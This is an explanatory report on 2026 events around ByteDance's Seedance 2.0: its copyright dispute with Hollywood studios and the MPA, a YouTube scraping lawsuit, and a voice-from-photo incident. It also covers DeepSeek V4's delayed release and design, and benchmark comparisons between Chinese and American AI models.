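On 11 February, the day before ByteDance officially launched Seedance 2.0, the filmmaker Ruairi Robinson posted a video of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. "This was a 2 line prompt in seedance 2," he wrote in the post, which is reproduced in PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026). Other users made clips that put film stars, superheroes and video-game characters together in dozens of combinations. AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026) reports that some of these clips had millions of views.

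The short prompt is important because Seedance also accepts images, so a user can supply a character like Spider-Man by uploading a picture. If the model can produce Cruise's face from text alone, it must have learned the face in training. Robinson's post mentions only the prompt, although that doesn't completely rule out added images.

### The studios' objections

The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, responded within about a day of the launch. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of using American copyrighted works "on a massive scale" and of launching a service without meaningful safeguards (Mann, 2026, *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement*).

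Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter accusing it of packaging Seedance "with a pirated library of Disney's copyrighted characters" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). Paramount Skydance, Warner Bros. Discovery, Netflix and Sony Pictures also sent letters.

By 16 February, ByteDance had promised to strengthen its safeguards. It was rushing to block famous characters and fake videos of celebrities, according to Ars Technica's *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”* (2026). ByteDance could add these blocks after the launch because it had kept the model's weights private and ran Seedance on its own servers, where it can reject a prompt, an uploaded picture or a finished video. If it had published the weights, users could have run the model without any filter. But a filter doesn't remove what the model has learned, and users can try to get round it by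 describing a character instead of naming it.

The promise did not satisfy the MPA, which sent its own cease-and-desist letter on 20 February, its first to a major AI company. According to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026), the MPA wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance a week to describe in writing what it had done. The letter included example videos the MPA had found on social media. These support its claim that Seedance copied well-known characters, but they can't show whether ByteDance's new filters worked, because users may have made the videos before ByteDance added the filters.

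On 17 March, US Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, and Peter Welch, a Democrat, asked ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, to shut down Seedance 2.0 (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Welch, Blackburn, Urge ByteDance to Immediately Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*, 2026). In their letter, they called the promised safeguards "a delay tactic" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn, Welch Call on ByteDance to Shut Down ‘Seedance 2.0’*).

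ByteDance's own paper, finished in April or later, somewhat undermines its position. The section on video editing results lists more accurate handling of "well-known IP references" as one of Seedance's strengths. IP (intellectual property) here presumably means famous characters and series. ByteDance may have permission to use some of them, but it was still advertising an ability close to the one the studios had complained about.

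### The August agreement

The MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reports that it covers Seedance and ByteDance's image generator, Seedream. Talks had begun shortly after the MPA's February letter. Rivkin now praised "constructive engagement" on "meaningful guardrails", according to Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026).

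The MPA's change of tone is fairly good evidence that ByteDance's filters had improved, since the studios had little reason to praise a company that was still copying their characters freely. It is unclear how much the filters had improved, because the public statements include no specific measures or failure rates.

The statements also don't mention a payment or a licence. The agreement therefore looks quite different from Disney's 2025 deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth $1 billion, which allowed Sora to use Marvel and Star Wars characters. The MPA and ByteDance appear to have agreed to keep such characters out of users' videos.

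None of the studios appears to have sued ByteDance over Seedance.

### International release and later versions

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in China first. The model's paper lists only Chinese services that offered it: the Doubao app, the video tool Jimeng and the cloud platform Volcano Engine. Despite the dispute with Hollywood, by August ByteDance was offering its Seedance models abroad through TikTok, the video editor CapCut and the creative tool Dreamina. In early November, overseas markets accounted for half of Seedance's revenue, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026), which cites the Chinese business site 36Kr.

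Seedance 2.5, released on 31 July, addressed some of the earlier limits. It generates up to 30 seconds of video at a time and accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). Users can also correct a moment in a video without regenerating the whole video. Liu reports that ByteDance recommends the model for making artificial videos to train robots and test self-driving cars.

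ByteDance then tried to win over professional filmmakers. It let 20 leading studios and directors try a 4K version from 22 October and opened it to other developers on 16 November, according to DoNews' *进剧组、入片场、登银幕*. The article, which reads like promotion, says two popular Chinese television dramas used Seedance for a seal and a mudslide. The next version, Seedance 3.0, may come out in late December. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) traces that date to a filmmaker's social media post, and ByteDance has not confirmed it.

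### The YouTube lawsuit

The agreement with the MPA concerns what Seedance produces, while a lawsuit in California concerns the data ByteDance used to train its video models. Three plaintiffs who publish on YouTube, including Ted Entertainment, accuse the company of illegally copying millions of YouTube videos as training data. ByteDance (2026) argued in a motion to dismiss that the plaintiffs had no standing to sue.

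In early October, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley let the case continue. She found it plausible that the plaintiffs had suffered harm and that ByteDance had bypassed at least some of YouTube's technical protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the plaintiffs could win if their accusations were true.

The plaintiffs' original complaint relied on a law against bypassing technical protections, so they don't have to show that any generated video resembles theirs. The public may not learn much about Seedance from the case, however. MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) names a different ByteDance model, MagicVideo, as an example of the models involved.

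### A voice from a photograph

Pan Tianhong, a Chinese technology blogger, showed publicly that Seedance could approximate his voice from just one photograph of his face. In another test, the model's video seemed to show parts of his company's office building that were not in the material he had supplied. ByteDance then suspended some voice features, according to ChinaTalk.

A photograph contains no information about a person's voice beyond clues such as age and sex. ByteDance had most likely trained the model on Pan's videos, which show his face while he speaks. His public videos would have been enough, and they may also have shown the building, so the tests are not good evidence that ByteDance used private data.

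ByteDance's ratings give this explanation some support. When users supplied a photograph and a recording, Seedance scored only 2.37 out of 5 for resemblance to the reference material. A model that often copies a voice poorly from a recording is unlikely to reproduce one from a face alone, unless it was trained on videos of that person. Repeating Pan's test with people who have never appeared in an online video would help show whether the explanation is correct.

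Blocking the names of film stars and well-known characters can't solve the problem this incident raised, because a company can't list everyone who has ever posted a video. Suspending the voice feature was a cruder solution, but it also protected people who weren't famous.

### Does Douyin explain the quality?

ChinaTalk reports that software engineers attributed Seedance's cinematic quality to the huge number of videos on ByteDance's app Douyin. The claim came from a South China Morning Post story. A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article points out that the person the newspaper quoted was not a ByteDance employee, so the claim is an outsider's opinion. ByteDance's paper neither confirms nor contradicts it.

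ChinaTalk finds the idea plausible for two reasons. Chinese companies have limited access to the best Nvidia chips, so something else must make up for the shortage of computing power. Video models also tend to have similar designs, so the difference is most likely the data, especially since American companies face closer scrutiny over copyright. But ByteDance hasn't published Seedance's design, so outsiders can't tell how similar it is to other models.

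Comparisons with other models also weaken the claim. Kuaishou runs a large short-video app and Google owns YouTube, yet both companies' models scored well below Seedance 2.0. The best evidence is Seedance 1.5, which ByteDance described in a report only about two months before releasing 2.0. ByteDance already owned Douyin then, but Seedance 1.5 scored 2.39 for motion, below Kling 3.0, Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro. To improve on it, ByteDance may have used more of Douyin's videos, but it may equally have improved the design, trained a larger model or adjusted the model more carefully after the main training.

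ByteDance does disclose one such adjustment. It asked evaluators to tell Seedance's videos from real ones and used the results to tune how the videos look. This could have contributed directly to the cinematic quality that the engineers attributed to Douyin. Douyin's archive probably helped ByteDance build a good video model, but it can't by itself explain why Seedance 2.0 was so much better than the previous version.

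## DeepSeek V4: expected in February, released in April

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, about ten weeks after the date in the first press reports. The company had never announced a date. Before the release, nearly everything published about V4 came from anonymous sources, a US official or users' guesses.

### The reports before the release

The expectation of a holiday release began on 9 January, when The Information (2026) reported that V4 would come in mid-February, citing two people familiar with DeepSeek's plans. They also said that V4 had beaten Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models at coding in tests by DeepSeek's employees. The Information cautioned that the schedule could change, according to Digital Today, a Korean technology site. Reuters could not verify the report, and DeepSeek did not respond to its questions, according to CGTN.

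DeepSeek raised expectations further in the week before the holiday, when it gave its chatbot a context window of 1 million tokens. According to ChinaTalk, the chatbot mentioned the new window when asked who it was. Users guessed that they were testing V4, which is plausible. By DeepSeek's later figures, its previous model, V3.2, needs nearly four times as much computing per token as the larger version of V4 at 1 million tokens, and ten times as much memory for the text, so it would have been expensive to offer free with such a window. But few people fill a window that size, and DeepSeek did not say which model it was running.

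ChinaTalk had found nothing official about V4 by 18 February. On 23 February, a senior US official said the model could come as soon as the following week, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). TechNode (2026) reports that the Financial Times gave the same week. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 tests China’s AI ambitions against US rivals* says the launch was supposed to come before China's annual parliamentary meetings, which began on 4 March, but V4 had not appeared by then.

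The reports became less reliable in March. TechBriefly (2026) wrote on 16 March that a "V4 Lite" had appeared on DeepSeek's website a week earlier. It also repeated a suggestion that two anonymous models on OpenRouter, Hunter Alpha and Healer Alpha, were early versions of V4. The article presented V4's partnerships with chip companies as fact, so a reader could easily have thought the model was already out.

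The April reports were more accurate. Chinese media reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told staff the model would be released that month (CnTechPost, *DeepSeek V4 launch expected this week following researcher's tweet*, 2026). On 8 April DeepSeek added a "Quick Mode" and an "Expert Mode" to its chatbot, and many in the industry thought Expert Mode was running a light test version of V4 (CnTechPost, *Chinese AI star DeepSeek targets late Apr for V4 model release*, 2026). DeepSeek did offer V4 through Expert Mode at the launch, but this doesn't show what the mode was running two weeks earlier.

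DeepSeek's change log has no entry between 1 December 2025, when the company released V3.2, and 24 April. The log mainly covers the models that DeepSeek sells to developers, so it might not include tests in the chatbot. But the gap is good evidence that developers could not buy V4 before 24 April, as "Lite" or under any other name. In its launch announcement, DeepSeek reminded readers to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company.

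### Explanations for the delay

The most popular explanation for the delay was that DeepSeek had trouble training V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips. Tech Jacks Solutions attributes this only to "analysis in the AI community". The idea probably came from an earlier delay in August 2025, when DeepSeek reportedly postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* identifies that model as R2, the planned successor to R1, and reports that the attempt failed even with Huawei engineers on site. Neither article shows that V4 had the same problem. The US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained the new model on Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced chip, which US rules bar from sale to China.

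A second version of the Huawei explanation concerns inference, or running the finished model, which needs different software work from training. A few days after the release, Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, wrote that DeepSeek had spent months reworking its software for Ascend chips (Bloomberg's *DeepSeek V4 delay shows shift to China chips, says CCTV account*, 2026). The account had a reason to present the delay as a step towards national self-reliance, and it cited no one at DeepSeek. Other evidence supports the claim that the work took place. Two anonymous sources told Reuters in late February that DeepSeek had given Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a head start of several weeks to prepare their software, but had given none to the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD (The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers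 including Nvidia*). A head start of several weeks could explain why V4 missed the holiday, but probably not the whole wait until late April.

DeepSeek may also have lacked the chips to serve a popular new model. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Waiting for DeepSeek* (2026), blamed the wait on limited access to Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek's service failed for nearly 12 hours in late March, which CnTechPost treats as a sign of scarce computing power. The best evidence is a warning DeepSeek itself gave on release day. Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that the company said V4 could serve only limited traffic until Huawei's Ascend 950PR systems shipped in large numbers in the second half of the year.

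DeepSeek documented a different problem in its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). During training, the model's prediction error repeatedly jumped, and going back to an earlier copy helped only temporarily. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the experts, which the expert selector seemed to make worse. Whenever a jump occurred, DeepSeek let the selector use slightly older parameters than the rest of the network. It also capped the extreme values. Both measures worked, although DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why. The report gives no dates, so the problem may have delayed DeepSeek by days or months.

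DeepSeek has not explained the timing and may not have regarded April as late. It was still testing V4 against Zhipu's GLM-5.1, which came out on 7 April, less than three weeks before V4.

### Pro and Flash

V4 comes in two sizes, both with open weights. Like the other open Chinese models, they are mixtures of experts.

| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash | V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion | 671 billion |
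| Active parameters | 49 billion | 13 billion | 37 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 43 | – |
| Experts (used per token, plus one shared) | 384 (6) | 256 (6) | – |
| Training text, in tokens | 33 trillion | 32 trillion | – |
| Computing per token at 1 million tokens | 27% of V3.2's | 10% | 100% |
| Memory for the text at 1 million tokens | 10% of V3.2's | 7% | 100% |

Before post-training, Flash beat V3.2 on most of DeepSeek's tests with about a third as many active parameters as V3.2. After post-training, Flash did worse than Pro on a set of short factual questions, scoring 34.1 to Pro's 57.9, but the two were much closer on mathematics.

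For post-training, DeepSeek made more than ten specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into one model through distillation. Zhipu had used a similar method in the last stage of training GLM-5, but it compared the teacher's and student's probabilities only for the token the student had generated. DeepSeek found that approach unstable, so it compared the probabilities for all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives the student more information at each step but takes far more memory, so DeepSeek had to write special software.

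### How V4 handles a million tokens

V4 builds on DeepSeek Sparse Attention, which GLM-5 uses. The indexer in that method has to score every earlier token. V4 reduces this computation by merging neighbouring tokens before scoring them.

The model alternates between two kinds of layers. In the first, compressed sparse attention, it merges the stored record of every 4 tokens into one entry. The indexer scores these entries, and attention reads the 1,024 highest-scoring ones in Pro or 512 in Flash. In the second, heavily compressed attention, the model merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries, with no indexer.

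Each merged entry is a weighted average:

C = Σⱼ sⱼ · cⱼ

Here cⱼ is a number in the record of token *j*, and sⱼ is its weight. The model calculates the weights from the text, and they add up to 1. Suppose four tokens have the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 and the weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The merged value is 0.2 + 0.8 + 1.8 + 3.2 = 6. (In the layers that merge 4 tokens, each average also includes the previous 4, which presumably helps with phrases that cross a boundary.)

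With 1 million tokens of text, the first kind of layer stores 250,000 entries, so the indexer has a quarter as many to score as it would with one entry per token. The second kind stores about 7,800. Since the layers alternate, the model stores about an eighth as many entries overall as it would with one per token. DeepSeek also stores most of the numbers at lower precision and runs the indexer with 4-bit numbers.

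Averaging can blur details such as an exact file name. To limit this, every layer also reads the latest 128 tokens without averaging. Earlier details survive only if the averages preserve them. In DeepSeek's test of finding items in long texts, V4's accuracy stayed stable up to 128,000 tokens and then declined noticeably. At 1 million tokens, V4 Pro scored 83.5, ahead of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.3) but well behind Claude Opus 4.6 (92.9). DeepSeek did not publish results for a version of V4 without averaging, so it is unclear how much of the decline averaging causes.

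The savings in the table are estimates for a full context window. On a short text, Pro probably needs more compute than V3.2, because it has a third more active parameters. The long window is most useful for agents. V3.2 discarded its earlier reasoning whenever the user sent a new message, while V4 keeps all of it when working with tools, so it doesn't have to reconstruct its plan.

### Nvidia and Huawei chips

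V4 could run on both Huawei and Nvidia chips from the first day. Huawei announced that its whole line of large Ascend systems was ready for V4 inference, according to Chow and Chen. Nvidia lists software for running the model on its Blackwell and older Hopper chips from launch day. If DeepSeek did keep V4 from Nvidia before the release, the effect on Nvidia's customers was small.

The technical report describes a way of exchanging data between chips while they calculate, which made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in general use. DeepSeek tested it on Nvidia and Huawei chips but published code only for Nvidia's.

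It is less clear which chips DeepSeek used for training. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, writes that DeepSeek said it had trained V4 on Ascend chips, but the main text of the technical report doesn't name any training chip. It refers to a "GPU cluster", and elsewhere uses "GPUs" for Nvidia's products and "NPUs" for Huawei's. This wording suggests that DeepSeek did at least much of the training on Nvidia chips, but doesn't show which model they were or how DeepSeek got them. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of the alleged smuggling, which it called "farfetched".

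### Rumours and results

| Before the release | Origin | What appeared in April |
|---|---|---|
| Release in mid-February | Anonymous sources, January | Preview on 24 April |
| Better at coding than Claude and GPT | DeepSeek employees' tests, reported anonymously | Only partly true |
| A window of 1 million tokens | The chatbot, February | True of both versions |
| Can generate images and video | Anonymous sources, around 1 March | False; V4 produces only text |
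| Works well on Huawei and Cambricon chips | Anonymous sources, around 1 March | True of Huawei; the report's main text does not mention Cambricon |
| About a trillion parameters | Press reports, April | 1.6 trillion in Pro, far fewer in Flash |
| Trained on Nvidia Blackwell | US official, February | Unconfirmed |
| DeepSeek will claim to have used Huawei chips for training | US official, February | No such claim in the technical report |

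The coding rumour is hard to judge because the sources named no tests or versions. In DeepSeek's measurements, Pro narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in programming contests. On 30 tasks from DeepSeek's engineers, it succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 70% for Claude Opus 4.5, a difference of one task. The January sources may have used a different test or picked favourable results.

Several outlets repeated the false report about V4's image and video abilities, which seems to have originated with the Financial Times. DeepSeek writes in the technical report that it is still working on adding such abilities. Since V4 lacks them, Healer Alpha, which worked with more than text, is unlikely to have been an early version.

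### A quieter reception than R1's

After R1, American technology shares lost as much as $1 trillion in value. V4 mainly moved Chinese shares, according to Gordon. SMIC, which makes the Ascend chips, rose 10% in Hong Kong, while MiniMax and Zhipu each fell by more than 9%. Investors seem to have treated V4 more as a threat to DeepSeek's Chinese rivals and good news for Huawei's suppliers than as a challenge to the American companies.

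R1 had surprised people by matching OpenAI, but they had been waiting for V4 since January. DeepSeek's announcement described V4-Pro as rivalling the best closed models, but the technical report puts it about three to six months behind them in reasoning. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same week. DeepSeek also had strong competition in China by then. V4-Pro solved 80.6% of a standard set of software bugs, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 solved 80.2%.

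DeepSeek asked 85 of its own developers and researchers whether V4-Pro could be their main coding model. Of these, 52% said yes and 39% leaned towards yes, though they complained of trivial mistakes and occasional overthinking. Use by outsiders is better evidence that V4 succeeded despite the quiet reception, since employees are not neutral judges of their company's product. In July, Flash was the second most used model on OpenRouter and Pro the fifth, according to figures from the state broadcaster that Liu cites.

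### From preview to official versions

DeepSeek released the official V4-Flash to developers on 31 July, slightly after its mid-July target and without the official Pro, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Releases Official V4-Flash Model as China’s AI Race Intensifies* (2026). The new Flash has the same design and size as the preview, and DeepSeek repeated only the post-training. Even so, it beat the preview of Pro, which has nearly four times as many active parameters. DeepLearning.AI's *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that independent tests had the same result. The April preview of Flash therefore performed well below what the model could do, which suggests that DeepSeek chose to release it before finishing the post-training.

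The official V4-Pro followed on 13 August. It scored 42.7% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 60.0% with them, up from 37.7% and 48.2% for the preview. DeepSeek gave both models three levels of reasoning effort and introduced lower off-peak prices to spread demand on its chips. At first, the official Pro was available only from DeepSeek's servers. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could not confirm that DeepSeek would publish the model's weights, but thought it likely because the company had published those of the preview and the official Flash.

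## How the models compared with American ones

The Chinese models of early 2026 came within a few points of the best American ones on well-known public coding tests. They were further behind on most tests with new or secret problems. Estimates of how far behind they were in time also depend on the tests, and range from about two months to about eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone.

### What the main tests measure

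SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a project's files and a written description of a bug, and has to change the code so that the project's tests pass. Django, a program for building websites, accounts for 231 of the problems, and the mathematics program SymPy for 75, so more than 60% of the score depends on two projects (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). The problems and their solutions are public, so a model may have been trained on them.

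Humanity's Last Exam tests specialised knowledge and reasoning with academic questions whose short answers a program can check. According to the makers' figures, M2.5 beat Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, 80.2% to 76.2%, but scored only about half as high on Humanity's Last Exam, 19.4% to 37.5%. M2.5's small size probably limits how many obscure facts it can store.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index combines about ten tests into one score out of 100. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) calls it the most popular measure of the gap between open and closed models, but warns that a single score doesn't show which abilities lag. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) finds that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the index's weight, and therefore treats the index as a measure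 of everyday usefulness.

### One harness for every model

A company usually tests its model in a harness it chose, so part of the score may come from the harness. In February, the SWE-bench team ran the leading models in the same simple harness, with the same instructions. The table compares the results with the companies' own figures. Brain Drip, a website about AI, lists the companies' figures for Opus 4.5, M2.5 and GLM-5 side by side.

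| Model | Maker's figure | SWE-bench team's run | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9 | 76.8 | −4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 75.6 | −5.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2 | 75.8 | −4.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 72.8 | −7.2 |
| GLM-5 | 77.8 | 72.8 | −5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8 | 71.4 | −5.4 |

All six models scored 4 to 7 points lower in the team's run than in their makers' figures. The three Chinese models trailed the three American ones by an average of 2.3 points in the makers' figures and 1.7 in the team's run. The gap hardly changed, so the Chinese companies' figures were no more flattering than the American ones. Willison points out that the run did not include GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's best coding model at the time, which may have made the American models look a little weaker.

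The order within the table means less, because one point is only five problems. M2.5's 0.2-point lead over Opus 4.6 amounts to one problem.

A harness controls a model's tools and history, and can also limit how long the model works. In MiniMax's own tests, changing the harness changed M2.5's score by up to four points. DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro, but CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, measured 74%. CAISI says its scores on this test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, software and token limits.

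The wording of a prompt can affect a model's score. For the mathematics problems in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers used a prompt from Zhipu that only asks for an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Scores were 5% to 10% lower without it, which is more than the difference between GLM-5.2 and any of the American models compared on those problems.

Testing every model in the same simple harness makes the comparison fairer, but few programmers use a harness that simple. Claude Code users, for example, get a model and a harness that Anthropic developed together, and the SWE-bench team's run does not measure how well the two work together.

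### New software problems

SWE-rebench avoids the problem of public answers by regularly collecting new faults from public code repositories. A model that finished training before a fault appeared cannot have memorised the solution. The table shows results from two runs. AI-Radar and Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* report the January results, and AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* reports the February results.

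| Model | January (48 problems) | February (57 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium effort) | 51.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.8 | – |
| GLM-5 | 42.1 | 62.8 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 39.6 | 54.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 37.9 | – |
| Qwen3.5 | – | 59.9 |

GLM-5 was 9.6 points behind Opus 4.6 in the January run and 2.5 points behind in the February run. The gap narrowed even more in the share of problems solved at least once in five attempts. GLM-5 solved 50% in January, against 70.8% for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and both models solved 70.2% in February.

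GLM-5 had not changed in that time. According to AI Productivity, the organisers had replaced a limit of 80 steps per problem with an allowance of 128,000 tokens of context, and had removed worked demonstrations. GLM-5 may have needed more than 80 steps on some problems. The problems were also different, and there were so few that each was worth about two points. A score near 50% on 48 problems has a standard error of about 7 points from the choice of problems alone, so neither run gives a precise estimate of the gap.

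M2.5's results are more consistent. It was level with Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified in the common harness but 11 to 12 points behind on the new problems in both runs. GLM-5 trailed M2.5 on the older test but beat it on the new problems both times. MiniMax trained M2.5 on many bugs from public repositories, which may have made it particularly good at the kind of problem in SWE-bench Verified. But Opus 4.5 narrowly beat Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and then did much worse than it on the new problems, so the older test can overstate an American model's ability too.

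### Puzzles, task lengths and Epoch's index

ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, some of which its organisers keep private. K2.5 scored lower on it than xAI's Grok 4, which was more than six months older, according to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*.

METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The same comment puts a Kimi K2 model from November 2025 at 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. METR had not tested a newer Chinese model by then, so its results do not cover the holiday releases.

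Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimated that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that closed models' task lengths double every 5.5 months. At that rate, they grow by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, in 4.4 months. When the best open model could handle a four-hour task, a closed model could therefore handle a task of about seven hours.

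The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates a model's general ability from its results on many tests and the difficulty of each test, so models can be compared even if they weren't all run on the same tests. K2.5 scored 148.2, GLM-5 146.6 and Qwen3.5-Plus 146.1, compared with 153.7 for GPT-5.2 and 155.3 for Opus 4.6.

One way to measure how far the Chinese models lagged is to find earlier American models with similar scores. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, which puts K2.5 nearly six months behind. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 147.3, slightly more than GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-Plus, which puts both about ten months behind.

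The difference between six and ten months is much less certain than it looks. K2.5 scored only 1.6 points more than GLM-5, whose plausible scores range from 143.9 to 153.0. K2.5 scored just above o3 and GLM-5 just below it, and GPT-5 came long after o3. Epoch AI's own average lag for the best open models since January 2026 is four months, up from an earlier estimate of three.

### How CAISI arrived at eight months

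The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, had already found mixed results before the holiday when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. The model beat GPT-5 on one set of mathematics problems, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved fewer software problems, 56.2% to 63.0%.

For V4 Pro, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on rented Nvidia chips. It used nine tests in five fields.

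| Test | What it measures | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber skills | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46 | 63 | 79 |
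| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96 | 94 | 99 |

V4 Pro scored higher than Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, but by small margins. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on cyber skills, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

To combine the results, CAISI used item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

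pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and the chance rises the further its ability exceeds the difficulty. CAISI used a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 tests, though not every model took every test. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high ability, while solving tasks that nearly every model solves adds little.

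CAISI then put the models' abilities on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, Opus 4.6 should have about a 76% chance and GPT-5.5 about a 93% chance.

CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and compared V4 Pro with the American models' progress. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier.

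CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's published results would put V4 Pro only about two months behind American models, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. DeepSeek itself was more modest, comparing V4 with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 in its technical paper, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The disagreement is therefore between DeepSeek's own estimate that V4 is three to six months behind and CAISI's estimate of eight months.

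### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Brand and Lambert (2026) argue in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the three tests where V4 Pro has the largest deficits have a huge influence on its overall score, and that each has a weakness. CAISI ran only part of the cyber test on V4 Pro and estimated the rest statistically. PortBench is private, so outsiders cannot examine it. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI used a different scoring method from the one used in the public rankings.

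CAISI's weighting supports their point about influence. It weights the five fields equally and splits each field's weight equally among its tests. If this applies to just the nine tests V4 Pro took, the cyber test and ARC-AGI-2 each count for a fifth of the result and PortBench for a tenth. These three tests then make up half of the result, while the three mathematics tests, where V4 Pro did better than Opus 4.6, share a fifth.

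CAISI's main defence is that it chose its tests before seeing the results. This is a good answer to the suspicion that it picked tests on which V4 Pro did badly, but it doesn't show that five equally weighted fields best summarise what people use a model for. CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

The objection to ARC-AGI-2 is weak because CAISI's scoring also lowers the American models' results. Opus 4.6 scored 63% in CAISI's scoring and about 69% officially, and GPT-5.5 scored 79% and 85%. V4 Pro would need to gain far more than six points from official scoring to catch up.

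Keeping PortBench private stops companies from training on its tasks, although critics are then unable to check whether the tasks are fair. The missing part of the cyber test is a better objection, because an estimate based on only some of the tasks has a larger margin of error.

Brand and Lambert also object that CAISI ran every model in the same basic agent with a fixed token limit, although companies train their models to work in fuller programs such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert point out that such tests make it look impossible for current models to rewrite a program in another language, yet developers had used AI to move Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from one language to another, changing a million lines.

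CAISI says it kept the token budgets and the agent fixed to make the results comparable. Its budget counts output tokens in full, new input tokens at 23%, and all input tokens, including repeated text, at another 2%. By the earlier estimate, an average M2.5 task used 100,000 output tokens and 3.42 million input tokens, a tenth of them new. That comes to roughly 247,000 weighted tokens, about half of CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified, so a model that needed more than about twice as many tokens would run out.

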